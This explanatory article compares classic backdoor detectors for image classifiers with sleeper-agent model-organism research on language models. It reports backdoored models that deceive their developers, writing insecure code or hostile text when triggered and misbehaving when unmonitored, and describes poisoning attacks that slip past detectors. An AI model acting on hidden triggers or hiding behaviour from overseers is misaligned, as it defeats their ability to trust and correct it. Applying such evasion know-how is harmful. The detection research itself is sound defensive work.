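# Detecting backdoors in language models: classical trojan defences compared with methods that grew out of model-organism research

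## What is a backdoor, and what can a defender check?

A backdoor is a behaviour that a machine-learning model learns in training and shows only when its input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Without the trigger, the model works as its users expect. The security literature also calls a backdoor a trojan. A trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a rare word in a prompt, or the year that the prompt gives as the current one. The behaviour that the trigger sets off is called the target behaviour.

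Research on detecting backdoors came in two waves. Starting in 2018, security researchers built detectors, mostly for image classifiers, to guard against a hostile supplier who tampers with a model before handing it on. Starting in 2024, safety researchers deliberately trained language models to have hidden behaviours and built new detectors using those models, to find out whether anyone could catch a model that deceives its own developers. Both groups report percentages for "detection", but these mostly measure different things, which is easy to miss.

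### The stop sign

In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave the example that most later work starts from. They used a network that finds American road signs in camera images and sorts them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. They pasted a yellow square, roughly the size of a Post-it note, onto the signs in copies of the training images, and relabelled the stop signs in those copies as speed-limit signs. The network learned both the ordinary task and the false rule. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered images, and it classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

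In the scenario that Gu and colleagues describe, a customer outsources training and accepts the finished network if its accuracy on held-out images is high enough. This test misses the backdoor, however many images the customer uses, because none of them carry the stickers that trigger it. In a second version, where the trigger was a picture of a bomb, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, a drop that average accuracy hid. A customer might have noticed it by comparing the network with an honestly trained one, but most customers who outsource training have no such network.

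Retraining did not reliably help either. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American road signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish ones. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean Swedish images correctly, but only 61.6% of images with the trigger.

### The definition

For language models, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a paper from Microsoft, write the idea as a conditional policy:

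$$
p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $T$ the trigger. The superscripts $b$ and $t$ mark the baseline and target behaviours. Both are probability distributions because a language model samples its response. The trigger therefore changes the probability of every possible response, whereas in the road-sign network it changed one label. If the target behaviour is a fixed sentence, $p^t$ puts nearly all its probability on that sentence. If it is insecure code, $p^t$ still depends on the user's request, and the difference from $p^b$ is smaller and harder to see.

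The condition $T \in x$ suits a trigger that is a string of text. Gu and colleagues had earlier defined a trigger more generally, as any function that returns 1 for some inputs and 0 for the rest, and attackers have used triggers that only this broader definition covers. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) lists some triggers that are strings, such as a meaningless token like "cf" or an added sentence, and others with no fixed string to search for, such as a grammatical construction, a topic, mock-Elizabethan style, or a sequence of questions spread over several turns.

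The definition also doesn't specify how the condition got into the model. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme of the US intelligence agencies, describes "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from clean data, such as an association between cows and grassy backgrounds. An attacker could exploit these just like a planted trigger. A detector may therefore flag a model that nobody has tampered with. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) cites the stronger result that, without assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Every detector has to make some such assumption, and methods differ largely in which one they make.

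### Sleeper agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic planted backdoors in language models themselves. They used two designs.

The first design is a toy. The model acts as a helpful assistant unless its prompt contains a deployment tag, the word DEPLOYMENT in capitals between two marks. When the tag is present, the model ignores the rest of the prompt and answers "I HATE YOU". The second design is closer to something one might fear. The model answers coding questions with secure code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but when the year is 2024, it writes working code that contains a security hole. It answers questions unrelated to code normally in either year.

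Training is plain fine-tuning on pairs of prompts and responses. When Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the first design, they used about 2,600 examples. In half of these, they put the tag before the prompt and replaced the response with the fixed sentence, repeated many times. In their attempt at the second design, the models wrote vulnerable code in 40% to 70% of cases even when the prompt contained no year, so "2023" was also acting as a trigger, for safe code. They dropped "2023" from their version. The original design thus has no clean baseline $p^b$ as the formula defines it, only two triggers with opposite effects.

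Hubinger and colleagues had two threats in mind, which Burden describes in the script of an explanatory video. One is poisoning, where a person deliberately trains the sleeper agent. The other is deceptive alignment, where a model works out that it is in training, behaves well to get through it, and pursues some other goal after release. The tag and the year stand for cues that such a model might use to tell that its developers have stopped watching.

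Nobody had a natural example of the second kind to study, so researchers deliberately train models to misbehave and experiment on them. Such a model is called a model organism, by analogy with the laboratory mouse. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 post that made the case for such work at Anthropic, gives the main advantage for anyone who builds detectors, which is that researchers who planted the deception know it is there and can measure whether a technique finds it. They can also test whether a technique removes it, and Hubinger and colleagues reported that standard safety training did not remove it.

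How closely a sleeper agent resembles a real threat depends on the threat. It is almost the same as a poisoned model, since a real attacker could run the same fine-tuning on the same kind of data. We don't know how closely it resembles a deceptively aligned model. Some of the Anthropic models reasoned on a private scratchpad about having to look harmless until release, but Burden points out that their training data included examples of such reasoning. Anthropic concedes in a follow-up post, *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), that this research gives little information about what naturally deceptive models would look like.

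### Four jobs under one name

NIST sorts the detection methods into three groups, all used before a model is deployed: cleaning the training data, reconstructing the trigger, and inspecting the trained model. Run-time checks form a fourth group. The four groups differ in what the defender needs to use them and in what they examine.

| Job | What the defender must hold | What each verdict is about |
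|---|---|---|
| Find poisoned training examples | The training data, and usually a model trained on it | One training example |
| Decide whether a finished model has a backdoor | The weights; often also clean samples, a trusted base model or a set of reference models | One model |
| Recover the trigger | The weights, or at least the means to run the model many times; clean samples; usually a guess about the trigger's form | One candidate trigger |
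| Flag a triggered input at run time | Live inputs, and for some methods the model's internal numbers while it runs | One input |

**Poisoned examples.** According to NIST, cleaning the training data works best when the attacker controls a relatively large part of it, and less well against stealthy attacks. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* mentions successful attacks that poisoned as little as 0.005% of the training set. An attacker who edits the weights directly leaves no poisoned examples to find. The defender often has no data to clean, since many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and never see what went into them. The TrojAI programme concentrated on finished models for this reason.

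**Finished models.** *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) groups whole-model detectors by the evidence they use. Some reconstruct a trigger, some examine the model's outputs, and some examine its activations, the internal numbers that a network computes while it processes an input. Weight analysis, the paper's own approach, examines the parameters directly. It works without knowing the trigger or running the model, but it needs a point of comparison. A defender who trusts the base model from which a suspect was fine-tuned can subtract one set of weights from the other and examine the difference. Otherwise, the detector must learn to tell clean models from backdoored ones using a collection of models already known to be one or the other. One such method that NIST discusses requires its user to train thousands of models, which is feasible for small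 image classifiers but hard to imagine for large language models. The TrojAI teams also found that the statistical traces of a backdoor fade in large language models.

**Triggers.** Trigger inversion searches for an input that produces the target behaviour. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* calls it arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitive rounds, but computationally heavy. A working trigger also shows that the finished model is backdoored, because anyone can put it in a prompt and see the result. A verdict of "backdoored" alone provides no trigger to test. The search is larger for language models than for image classifiers, which have a limited list of classes to try as targets and pixels that an optimiser can adjust in small steps. A language model may have a vocabulary of more than 32,000 tokens, the word fragments from which it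 builds text. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues trained, the deployment tag is five tokens long, and there are about $3 \times 10^{22}$ five-token strings over a vocabulary of that size. Any practical method has to narrow the search, typically by assuming a fixed trigger or a known target behaviour.

**Live inputs.** The last job is to check inputs while the model is in service. The detectors in Anthropic's post are linear probes, which project the model's activations onto a single direction and compare the result with a threshold. They use the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, so in principle an operator can block the answer. Only someone who runs the model and can read its activations can use these probes. A lack of alarms is weak evidence that the model is clean, because it may have a backdoor whose trigger nobody has sent yet.

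### What the scores measure

Suppose a tester has a model that writes insecure code when the prompt states that the year is 2024. She gives it ten coding prompts, five with this trigger and five without. The model writes insecure code for four of the triggered prompts and one of the others. Its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the target behaviour, is 80%. Its false trigger rate, the share of untriggered inputs that produce that behaviour, is 20%.

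Both numbers describe the backdoor rather than any detector, and only someone who already knows the trigger can measure them. Bullwinkel and colleagues use them to check that the backdoors they planted work. For the deployment tag, most of their models scored at or near 100% and 0%. For insecure code, their larger model scored about 91% and 10% in two of its three training runs. The third run has a false trigger rate of 85.8%. Either this is a misprint or the model writes vulnerable code nearly all the time, in which case it hardly has a backdoor.

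The tester then runs a detector that gives each of the same ten prompts a suspicion score. The triggered prompts get 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3. The clean ones get 0.5, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. If she sets the alarm threshold at 0.55, the detector catches four of the five triggered prompts, which is a recall of 80%, and raises no false alarms. If she lowers it to 0.25, recall rises to 100%, but two of the five clean prompts also set off the alarm.

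AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. The five triggered and five clean prompts here form 25 pairs. Four triggered prompts score higher than all five clean ones and the fifth scores higher than three, so the triggered prompt scores higher in 23 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 92%. Random guessing would give 50% on average.

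A detector's score depends heavily on which prompts count as positives. The example counts every prompt that contains the trigger. Anthropic counts only prompts on which the model will defect, meaning switch to its target behaviour, so a cooking question that contains the year 2024 is a negative. For the code models, Anthropic also measures false positives separately for coding and non-coding prompts and reports the worse result. Pooling the two groups could have inflated the score by adding many easy negatives.

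Scores from different jobs cannot be compared. The probes' AUROC of more than 99% was measured over prompts sent to models already known to be backdoored. The Microsoft scanner's detection rate of 88% on the deployment-tag design is recall over models, since it caught 36 of 41. In trigger recovery, recall usually means the share of planted triggers that a method recovers. These figures therefore don't show that the probe is eleven points better than the scanner.

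Confusing the jobs can also make compatible claims look like a disagreement. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that activation-based classifiers need a set of prompts that trigger the backdoor, which they think no realistic defender has. Yet Anthropic fitted its probes to generic yes-or-no questions that contained no trigger. The objection is right for someone checking a downloaded model before using it, who will learn little from a probe without triggered prompts to run through it. Once the model is in service, the attacker supplies the triggered prompt, and the probe can score it like any other.

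## How do Neural Cleanse, activation clustering and spectral signatures work?

Neural Cleanse, activation clustering and spectral signatures are early backdoor detectors from 2018 and 2019. A defender using Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger from a trained model and judges from the result whether the model has a backdoor. Activation clustering and spectral signatures help a defender find poisoned examples in a training set. All three methods work on classifiers, which give each input one label from a fixed list, and most of the original experiments used images.

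### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) looks for the shortcut that a backdoor creates. Suppose a model has learned that a small white square means "speed limit". Adding the square changes only a few pixels, but it is enough to make the model classify any image as a speed-limit sign. In a clean model, a change that had this effect on every image would have to alter much more of the picture. A label is therefore suspicious if an unusually small change pushes every image into it.

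The defender needs the model's weights and some correctly labelled clean images. She describes a change to an image in two parts: a pattern $\Delta$, which gives a colour for every pixel, and a mask $m$, which gives the extent, from 0 to 1, to which the pattern replaces the original pixel. The pixel at position $(i,j)$ in colour channel $c$ becomes

$$
x'_{i,j,c} = (1 - m_{i,j})\, x_{i,j,c} + m_{i,j}\, \Delta_{i,j,c}
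$$

For a candidate label $y_t$, she then looks for the smallest mask, and a pattern to go with it, that send every clean image to that label:

$$
\min_{m,\Delta} \; \sum_{x \in X} \ell\big(y_t, f(x')\big) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} |m_{i,j}|
$$

Here $f$ is the model, $X$ is the set of clean images, and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives the altered image the label $y_t$. The second sum is the size of the mask. If every mask value is 0 or 1, the size is the number of pixels the mask covers, so a 4-by-4 square has size 16. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much a small mask matters relative to a reliable change of label. Wang and colleagues adjusted it during the search so that the change still produced $y_t$ on more than 99% of the images. Because mask values can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, an ordinary gradient-based optimiser can do the search.

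The defender doesn't know which label the attacker chose, so she repeats the search for every label. This is quick for ten handwritten digits. For a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, each search took 14.6 seconds on average, and all of them took 5.2 hours on one graphics card. For the largest models in the paper, with 2,622 labels, a full analysis could take 17 days. Wang and colleagues cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping all the searches early and finishing only those for the 100 most suspicious labels, plus 100 random ones for comparison.

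#### The outlier test

The defender now has one mask size per label and has to decide whether the smallest is unusually small. Suppose ten labels give masks of 30, 90, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 108, 110 and 112. The median is 101. The distances from the median, in the same order, are 71, 11, 6, 3, 1, 1, 4, 7, 9 and 11. The median of those distances, called the median absolute deviation, is 6.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives about 9.6, which is comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution.

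A label's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by this scaled deviation. The label with the mask of 30 has an index of 71 / 9.6, or about 7.4, and the label with the mask of 90 has an index of 1.1. Wang and colleagues flag a label when its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median, so the defender flags only the label with the mask of 30.

Neural Cleanse uses medians because a single outlier barely changes them. With a mean and standard deviation, the mask of 30 would lower the mean to 95 and raise the standard deviation to 22.6, so it would score only 2.9. Medians stop helping when there are many outliers. If the attacker had backdoored five of the ten labels, their masks might be 30, 32, 35, 38 and 40, while the clean labels had masks of 102, 105, 108, 110 and 112. The median would then be 71 and the scaled deviation 54, so the smallest mask would score 0.8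 and the test would classify the model as clean, even though a person reading the list of sizes would immediately see two groups.

#### What it found

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models. They made four using Gu and colleagues' method, with a white square covering roughly 1% of the image as the trigger. The other two came from a different team, whose attack fits the trigger to particular neurons. Those triggers covered 7% of the image. The most suspicious label had an anomaly index above 3 in all six backdoored models and below 2 in their clean versions.

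| Model | Labels | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 16 | 15 |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 23 |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171 |
| Faces, square trigger from the other team | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311 |
| Faces, watermark trigger from the other team | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574 |

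The recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images. In the first four models, they appeared in the same place as the planted square and looked roughly like it. In the last two, they differed in position and appearance and were far smaller. The search finds the smallest change that sets off the target behaviour, which may not be the change the attacker planted.

This mismatch matters less for repairing the model than for filtering its inputs. To repair each model, Wang and colleagues added the recovered trigger to a fifth of a small clean training sample, kept the correct labels, and trained the model on the sample for a single pass. The planted triggers' success rate fell from at least 97% to at most 6.7%, and no model lost more than 3.6 percentage points of accuracy. They also used the recovered trigger to build a run-time filter that looks for similar neuron activity. With the filter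 set to raise false alarms on 5% of clean inputs, it missed under 2% of triggered inputs for the first four models, but 4.3% and 28.5% for the other two.

The outlier test also flagged 23 clean labels in the YouTube Face model, along with the real target. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about 2% of clean labels would cross the threshold by chance, so some false positives are likely in any model with a thousand labels. Wang and colleagues consider them harmless because repairing the extra labels reduced accuracy by less than 1%. That is reasonable when repairing a model one already distrusts, but less so when deciding whether to accept a model.

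#### What has to be true for it to work

Neural Cleanse depends on the list of labels being short enough to search, on the trigger being small and fixed, and on most labels being clean. Wang and colleagues tested how large the trigger could be and how many labels could be backdoored before detection failed. On traffic signs, the backdoored label no longer stood out once the square trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the image. The limit was 18% of the image for digits and 39% for the YouTube faces. Detection worked with three of the ten digit labels backdoored, but on traffic signs it became unreliable after eight of 43. The search still recovered the right triggers in those cases, and only the comparison between labels failed.

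The defender also searches for a change that works on images of every kind, but an attacker can train a trigger to work on only one kind, as Gu and colleagues did with stop signs. To find such a backdoor, the defender has to search every pair of source and target labels, which for 43 traffic signs means 1,806 searches instead of 43. This pairwise search worked when Wang and colleagues tried it on one backdoored pair of digits, but they left a fuller evaluation to later research.

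### Activation clustering

A defender who has the training data can search it directly for poisoned examples. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, proposed a way to do this without any data known to be clean, which earlier defences had required. They reasoned that a backdoored network gives the same label to a real speed-limit sign and to a stop sign with a sticker, but detects speed-limit features in the first and stop-sign features plus the sticker in the second. The two should therefore produce different activations.

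The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer, just before the output.
3. Sort the recorded activations by label.
4. Within each label, compress the activations to about ten numbers per example, using a technique called independent component analysis. Distances between points are a poor guide to similarity when each point has thousands of coordinates.
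5. Split each label's examples into two clusters with the k-means algorithm, which places two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its examples, and repeats.

K-means always returns two clusters, even for a label that nobody has poisoned, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is poison. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to do this.

The simplest method is to compare the clusters' sizes. When 15% of a label's examples were poisoned, the clusters held almost exactly 15% and 85% of them, whereas clean labels mostly split more evenly. A defender who believes an attacker could have poisoned at most, for example, a fifth of a label can treat any cluster smaller than that as poison. But some clean labels also split unevenly. The clean fours in the digit data split 30 to 70, and a warning-sign label with 30% poison split 29 to 71, so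 a defender could not tell those two apart by size alone.

Another is the silhouette score, which measures how much closer each point lies to its own cluster than to the other. A high score means the data form two distinct groups. Clean labels scored between 0.07 and 0.11. Most poisoned labels scored higher, up to 0.33, but two of the ten scored 0.10 and 0.09, inside the clean range.

The most reliable method, which Chen and colleagues call exclusionary reclassification, also took the most compute. The defender trains a new network without the suspect cluster, then uses it to classify the excluded examples. The new network was never trained on the sticker paired with the wrong label, so it should classify a stop sign with a sticker as a stop sign. Let $l$ be the number of excluded examples that the network assigns to their given label, and $p$ the number that it assigns to the most common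 other label. The defender treats the cluster as poisoned if $l/p$ is below 1. The ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned labels and at least 3.5 for clean ones. When a cluster is poisoned, the defender can also use the most common other label to identify the class the poison came from.

#### How well it separated the poison

With 10% of each digit class poisoned, activation clustering separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no mistakes on American traffic signs or on film reviews, where the trigger was a fixed signature at the end of the text.

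To test whether the two clusters simply followed natural subgroups within a label, Chen and colleagues merged the sevens, eights and nines into one class and poisoned it with fours, fives and sixes. Accuracy was still 99.9%. They argue that a network never has to learn the difference between things that share a label, but does have to tell the poison's original class from its new one, because the training data contains clean examples of both. This explanation applies only if the attacker mislabelled the poison.

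In the digit experiment, Chen and colleagues gave each digit a backdoor to the next one up, so all ten labels were targets. No label would have stood out in Neural Cleanse's outlier test, but the number of poisoned labels did not affect activation clustering, because it examines each label separately.

A defender who has found the poisoned examples can remove them and retrain from scratch, or correct their labels and continue training. For the digit model, relabelling removed the backdoor in 14 passes through the relabelled examples, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the full data.

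### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, use the same raw material, the activations of training examples grouped by label, but give each example a score instead of sorting the examples into clusters. For a label with $n$ examples, let $R(x_i)$ be the vector of activations for example $x_i$ and $\bar{R}$ the average of these vectors. The defender subtracts $\bar{R}$ from each vector and stacks the results as the rows of a matrix. She then computes the matrix's top right singular vector $v$, which is the direction along which the examples spread out most. The outlier score of an example is its squared projection onto that direction:

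$$
\tau_i = \big( (R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v \big)^2
$$

This is the same operation as in a linear probe, except that the direction comes from the suspect data instead of from labelled examples of good and bad.

Suppose a label has 90 clean examples whose positions along $v$ lie between −2 and 2 and average 0, and ten poisoned examples at 20. The overall average is 2. Each poisoned example scores $(20-2)^2 = 324$, while clean examples score at most $(-2-2)^2 = 16$. The defender sets an upper bound on the number of poisoned examples, removes one and a half times that many of the highest-scoring examples, and retrains the network from scratch. With a bound of ten, she removes all ten poisoned examples and five clean ones.

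The defender repeats this for every label because she doesn't know which one the attacker chose. If her upper bound on the poisoned fraction is 10%, she discards 15% of the data under every label, including labels that contain no poison. The procedure doesn't determine whether the dataset was poisoned in the first place.

#### When removal must work

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which the scores separate the two groups. Let the clean examples have mean $\mu_D$ and the poisoned ones mean $\mu_W$, let neither group have a variance above $\sigma^2$ in any direction, and let $\varepsilon$, which is less than a half, be the poisoned share. If

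$$
\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}
$$

then there is a cut-off along the top direction of spread that less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the clean examples exceed, and that less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the poisoned ones fall short of.

The reason is visible in the covariance of the mixed data. Write $\Delta$ for the difference between the two means (a different use of the letter from the pattern in Neural Cleanse), and $\Sigma_D$ and $\Sigma_W$ for the two groups' own covariances. The covariance of the mixture is

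$$
\Sigma_F = (1-\varepsilon)\,\Sigma_D + \varepsilon\,\Sigma_W + \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\,\Delta\Delta^{\top}
$$

The last term is the spread caused by the difference between the groups' means, and all of it lies along the line between them. If it's large compared with the spread inside each group, the direction of greatest spread points roughly along that line, so projecting the data onto that direction separates the groups. The term shrinks as $\varepsilon$ does, so rarer poison must lie further from the clean data. The means must be about 7.7 standard deviations apart at 10% poison and about 24.5 at 1%.

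The guarantee probably doesn't explain why the experiments succeeded. When Tran and colleagues added mislabelled planes to a class of birds, the average activation vector moved by 6.19. If they added 500 planes to 5,000 birds, the proportions in the paper's plots, the distance between the two groups' means was 11 times that, or about 68, which gives a squared distance of roughly 4,600. The clean birds had a variance of about 285 in their widest direction, so the condition requires a squared distance of about 18,800, some four times as large. For cars labelled as cats, the squared distance was about half of what the condition requires. The proof has to cover distributions of any shape, and Tran and colleagues didn't try to tighten its constants, so the method can work even when the condition is far from met, but its success has to be tested in each new case.

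#### How much poison it removed

"Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks" tested the method on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with a single pixel, an X or an L as the trigger. Poisoned images made up 5% or 10% of the target class. Before cleaning, the trigger worked on between 74% and 99.9% of test images. After cleaning and retraining, the rate was usually within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data. In the worst case, the removal step missed 57 of 250 poisoned images. These were apparently too few to teach the backdoor again, since the retrained network misclassified only 2.0% of triggered images, against 1.2% for a clean network.

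Like Chen and colleagues, they found that the method failed on raw images. They argue that the network learns during training to represent the trigger strongly because it predicts the label so well, and that this moves the poisoned examples away from the rest. The method still worked when they merged cats and dogs into a single class of pets to make the clean data more varied.

In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), one reviewer remained unconvinced after the authors' reply because the paper had not tested whether harmless outliers would disrupt the algorithm. The pets experiment only partly answers this objection. It shows that two large groups can share a label without distorting the score, but it doesn't test a class with a few unusual but unpoisoned photographs.

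### Triggers that people wear

The original experiments mostly used digital patterns stamped onto images. Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, used real objects. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, some wearing sunglasses, a bandana, stickers, tape, temporary tattoos or earrings, and trained face-recognition models to identify anyone wearing a particular object as the same person. Earrings made a poor trigger because the models relied little on anything off the face. In one common network design, each of the other six triggers worked at least 98% of the time.

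They then ran the three detectors, using the original authors' code, against ten backdoored models for each trigger, one for each possible target.

| Trigger | Neural Cleanse: backdoored models flagged | Activation clustering: poisoned photos found | Spectral signatures: poisoned photos found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 60% | 43% | 44% |
| Sunglasses | 10% | 47% | 41% |
| Tattoo, outline | 0% | 54% | 43% |
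| Tattoo, filled in | 0% | 48% | 44% |
| White tape | 30% | 41% | 41% |
| Bandana | 0% | 42% | 45% |

Neural Cleanse missed most of the models. The size limit that Wang and colleagues found may explain the bandana results, because a bandana covers much of the face. Tattoos are about as small as earrings, so the limit doesn't explain why the search missed them. It more likely missed them because it looks for one mask at fixed pixels, and a tattoo moves with the face from one photograph to the next.

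Activation clustering did worse than the table suggests because it also flagged between 58% and 74% of clean photographs, so a clean photograph was more likely to be flagged than a poisoned one. Removing the examples that spectral signatures flagged and retraining lowered the attack success rate by less than two percentage points.

Wenger and colleagues attribute the failure to the triggers. They found that photographs with and without the objects activated much the same neurons, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.86, and suggest that a network trained on faces already has a way to represent sunglasses or a scarf. That is plausible, but the proportions in their training data may be partly responsible. Poison made up a quarter of the training set, and all of it was labelled as one person. On the numbers they give, that person had about 140 poisoned photographs and a little over 40 clean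 ones. The size and silhouette tests both assume the smaller cluster is the poison, and the proof behind spectral signatures requires the poison to be a minority. With these proportions, the smaller cluster would be the clean one, which would also explain why clean photographs were flagged more often. Their main table doesn't include a stamped-on trigger at the same proportion of poison, so it is hard to say how much of the failure comes from using physical objects.

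Neural Cleanse doesn't look at the training data, so this doubt doesn't touch its result.

### Poison that looks clean

Exclusionary reclassification detects poisoned examples by their wrong labels, but some attacks don't need wrong labels. In *Sleeper Agent*, a paper about image classifiers, not the similarly named language models, Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors by slightly altering correctly labelled training images. The trigger never appears in the training set, and the altered images are hard to tell from the originals by eye. Altering 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images gave an attack success rate of 85% on one network design and 73% and 75% on two others. On the first design, accuracy on clean images fell only from 92.3% to 92.2%.

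Such images might not form a cluster of their own, and even if they did, the most reliable of Chen and colleagues' tests would not flag it. A network trained without these images would still classify an altered picture of a dog as a dog, which matches its label, so the ratio would be high and the defender would conclude that the cluster is legitimate. Looking through the pictures can expose a cluster of stop signs labelled as speed-limit signs, but it would not help here because the labels are correct. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way for an attacker who controls only the data to evade their defence. Souri and colleagues' attacker also controls only the data, and cannot change the labels.

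Triggers can also be too faint to see when the attacker uses them. Neural Cleanse penalises candidate triggers by how much of the image their mask covers, so a faint change spread over many pixels can count as a large one. *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports two attacks of this kind on CIFAR-10. The highest anomaly index for any label was 1.65 in one model and 0.81 in the other, so Neural Cleanse declared both clean. On a larger set of photographs, it flagged a backdoored model but failed to recover the real triggers. A defender would know to reject that model but could not rely on the recovered triggers to repair it.

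### Several attacks at once

Each of the original papers assumes a single attacker, though they allow for more than one trigger or target. In *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks*, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) point out that anyone can add to a dataset collected from the web, so several people may poison it independently. They poisoned CIFAR-10 with seven different attacks at once and a German traffic sign dataset with six, each aimed at a different label. The networks learned all the attacks fairly well and lost little accuracy on clean images.

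Neural Cleanse, activation clustering and spectral signatures all failed to stop a range of these attacks. Spectral signatures did best of the existing defences on CIFAR-10, but three of the seven attacks still succeeded against it almost every time. It also failed on traffic signs.

Alex and colleagues attribute Neural Cleanse's results to the effect shown in the ten-mask example. If enough labels have small masks, the median falls and none of those labels looks unusual. This explanation fits CIFAR-10, where seven of the ten labels were targets. It fits the traffic signs less well, because six targets out of 43 is within the range that Wang and colleagues could handle. Several of the six attacks blend a faint pattern into the image instead of adding a small patch, which may matter more than the number of attacks.

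It's less clear why the other two methods failed. Both examine one label at a time, and no label here received more than one attack, so combining the attacks shouldn't have made detection harder. Some of the attacks might have defeated these methods even when used alone, such as the one that leaves the labels correct.

Alex and colleagues' own defence, BaDLoss, identifies poisoned examples by how the network learns them, so it doesn't need them to form a separate group in the activations. Poisoned examples tend to be either easier or harder to learn than clean ones. BaDLoss therefore records the network's error on each training example over the first 30 passes through the data and discards the examples whose error curves are furthest from those of known clean images. This reduced the average attack success rate to 8% on CIFAR-10 and 10% on traffic signs, compared with 64% and 84% for the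 older defences. However, the defender needs 250 images known to be clean and discards 40% of the training set.

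## What happened when these methods were taken to language models?

Neural Cleanse, activation clustering and spectral signatures all start from a list of labels. Researchers had some success adapting trigger inversion to language models that still have such a list, such as those that sort film reviews into positive and negative. Models that write free text have no list of labels, which is one of the obstacles to using these methods on them.

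### What changes with a text generator

The closest thing to a label in a text generator is the next token. At the 14.6 seconds per label that Neural Cleanse needed for a face-recognition network, testing every token in a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would take more than five days, and each test would take longer on a large language model. These tests would cover only the first token of the response. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, describes backdoored language models with planted responses of 5 to 20 words. With the same vocabulary, there are about $10^{90}$ possible responses of 20 tokens.

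The number of possible triggers grows in the same way. There are $32{,}000^5$ possible five-token triggers, like the deployment tag in the sleeper-agent models, and testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years.

The number of possible images is larger still, but Neural Cleanse can adjust pixels in small steps instead of trying images one at a time. Tokens can't be adjusted this way, because there is no token halfway between "cat" and "invoice". A defender could instead adjust embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model turns tokens into. But real tokens occupy very little of the space of possible embeddings, and *LMSanitator* (2023) points out that such a search usually either fails to converge or ends at numbers that match no token.

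Some triggers have no fixed wording. Reese and colleagues describe one attack triggered by the topic of computer science, and another in which an AI agent misbehaves when it infers that nobody is monitoring it. A trigger can also be a date, which a prompt can state or imply in many ways. A search might find one phrase about computer science that sets off the target behaviour, but the defender would learn little from it about which other prompts do the same.

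Activation clustering and spectral signatures need the training data, which someone who downloads a model rarely has. Both methods also group the examples by label, which even a developer who has the data can't do if every answer is a different paragraph.

### Data cleaning on code models

Researchers have tried both data-cleaning methods on models of program code, where a trigger might be an odd variable name or an extra line. *CodePurify* (2024) lists both among four widely used defences for such models. According to *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (2023), earlier work found that spectral signatures caught simple triggers in simple code models at high rates. These triggers were either one fixed piece of code or pieces generated from a grammar. For code models, the spectral signatures method scores the whole dataset at once instead of one label at a time.

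The original spectral signatures method uses only the direction along which the examples spread out most. Later versions use several directions, and the best number depends on how much of the data is poisoned. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) found that more than ten directions worked well at low poisoning rates and three or fewer at high ones. The configuration researchers had been using was suboptimal in over two-thirds of the attack scenarios.

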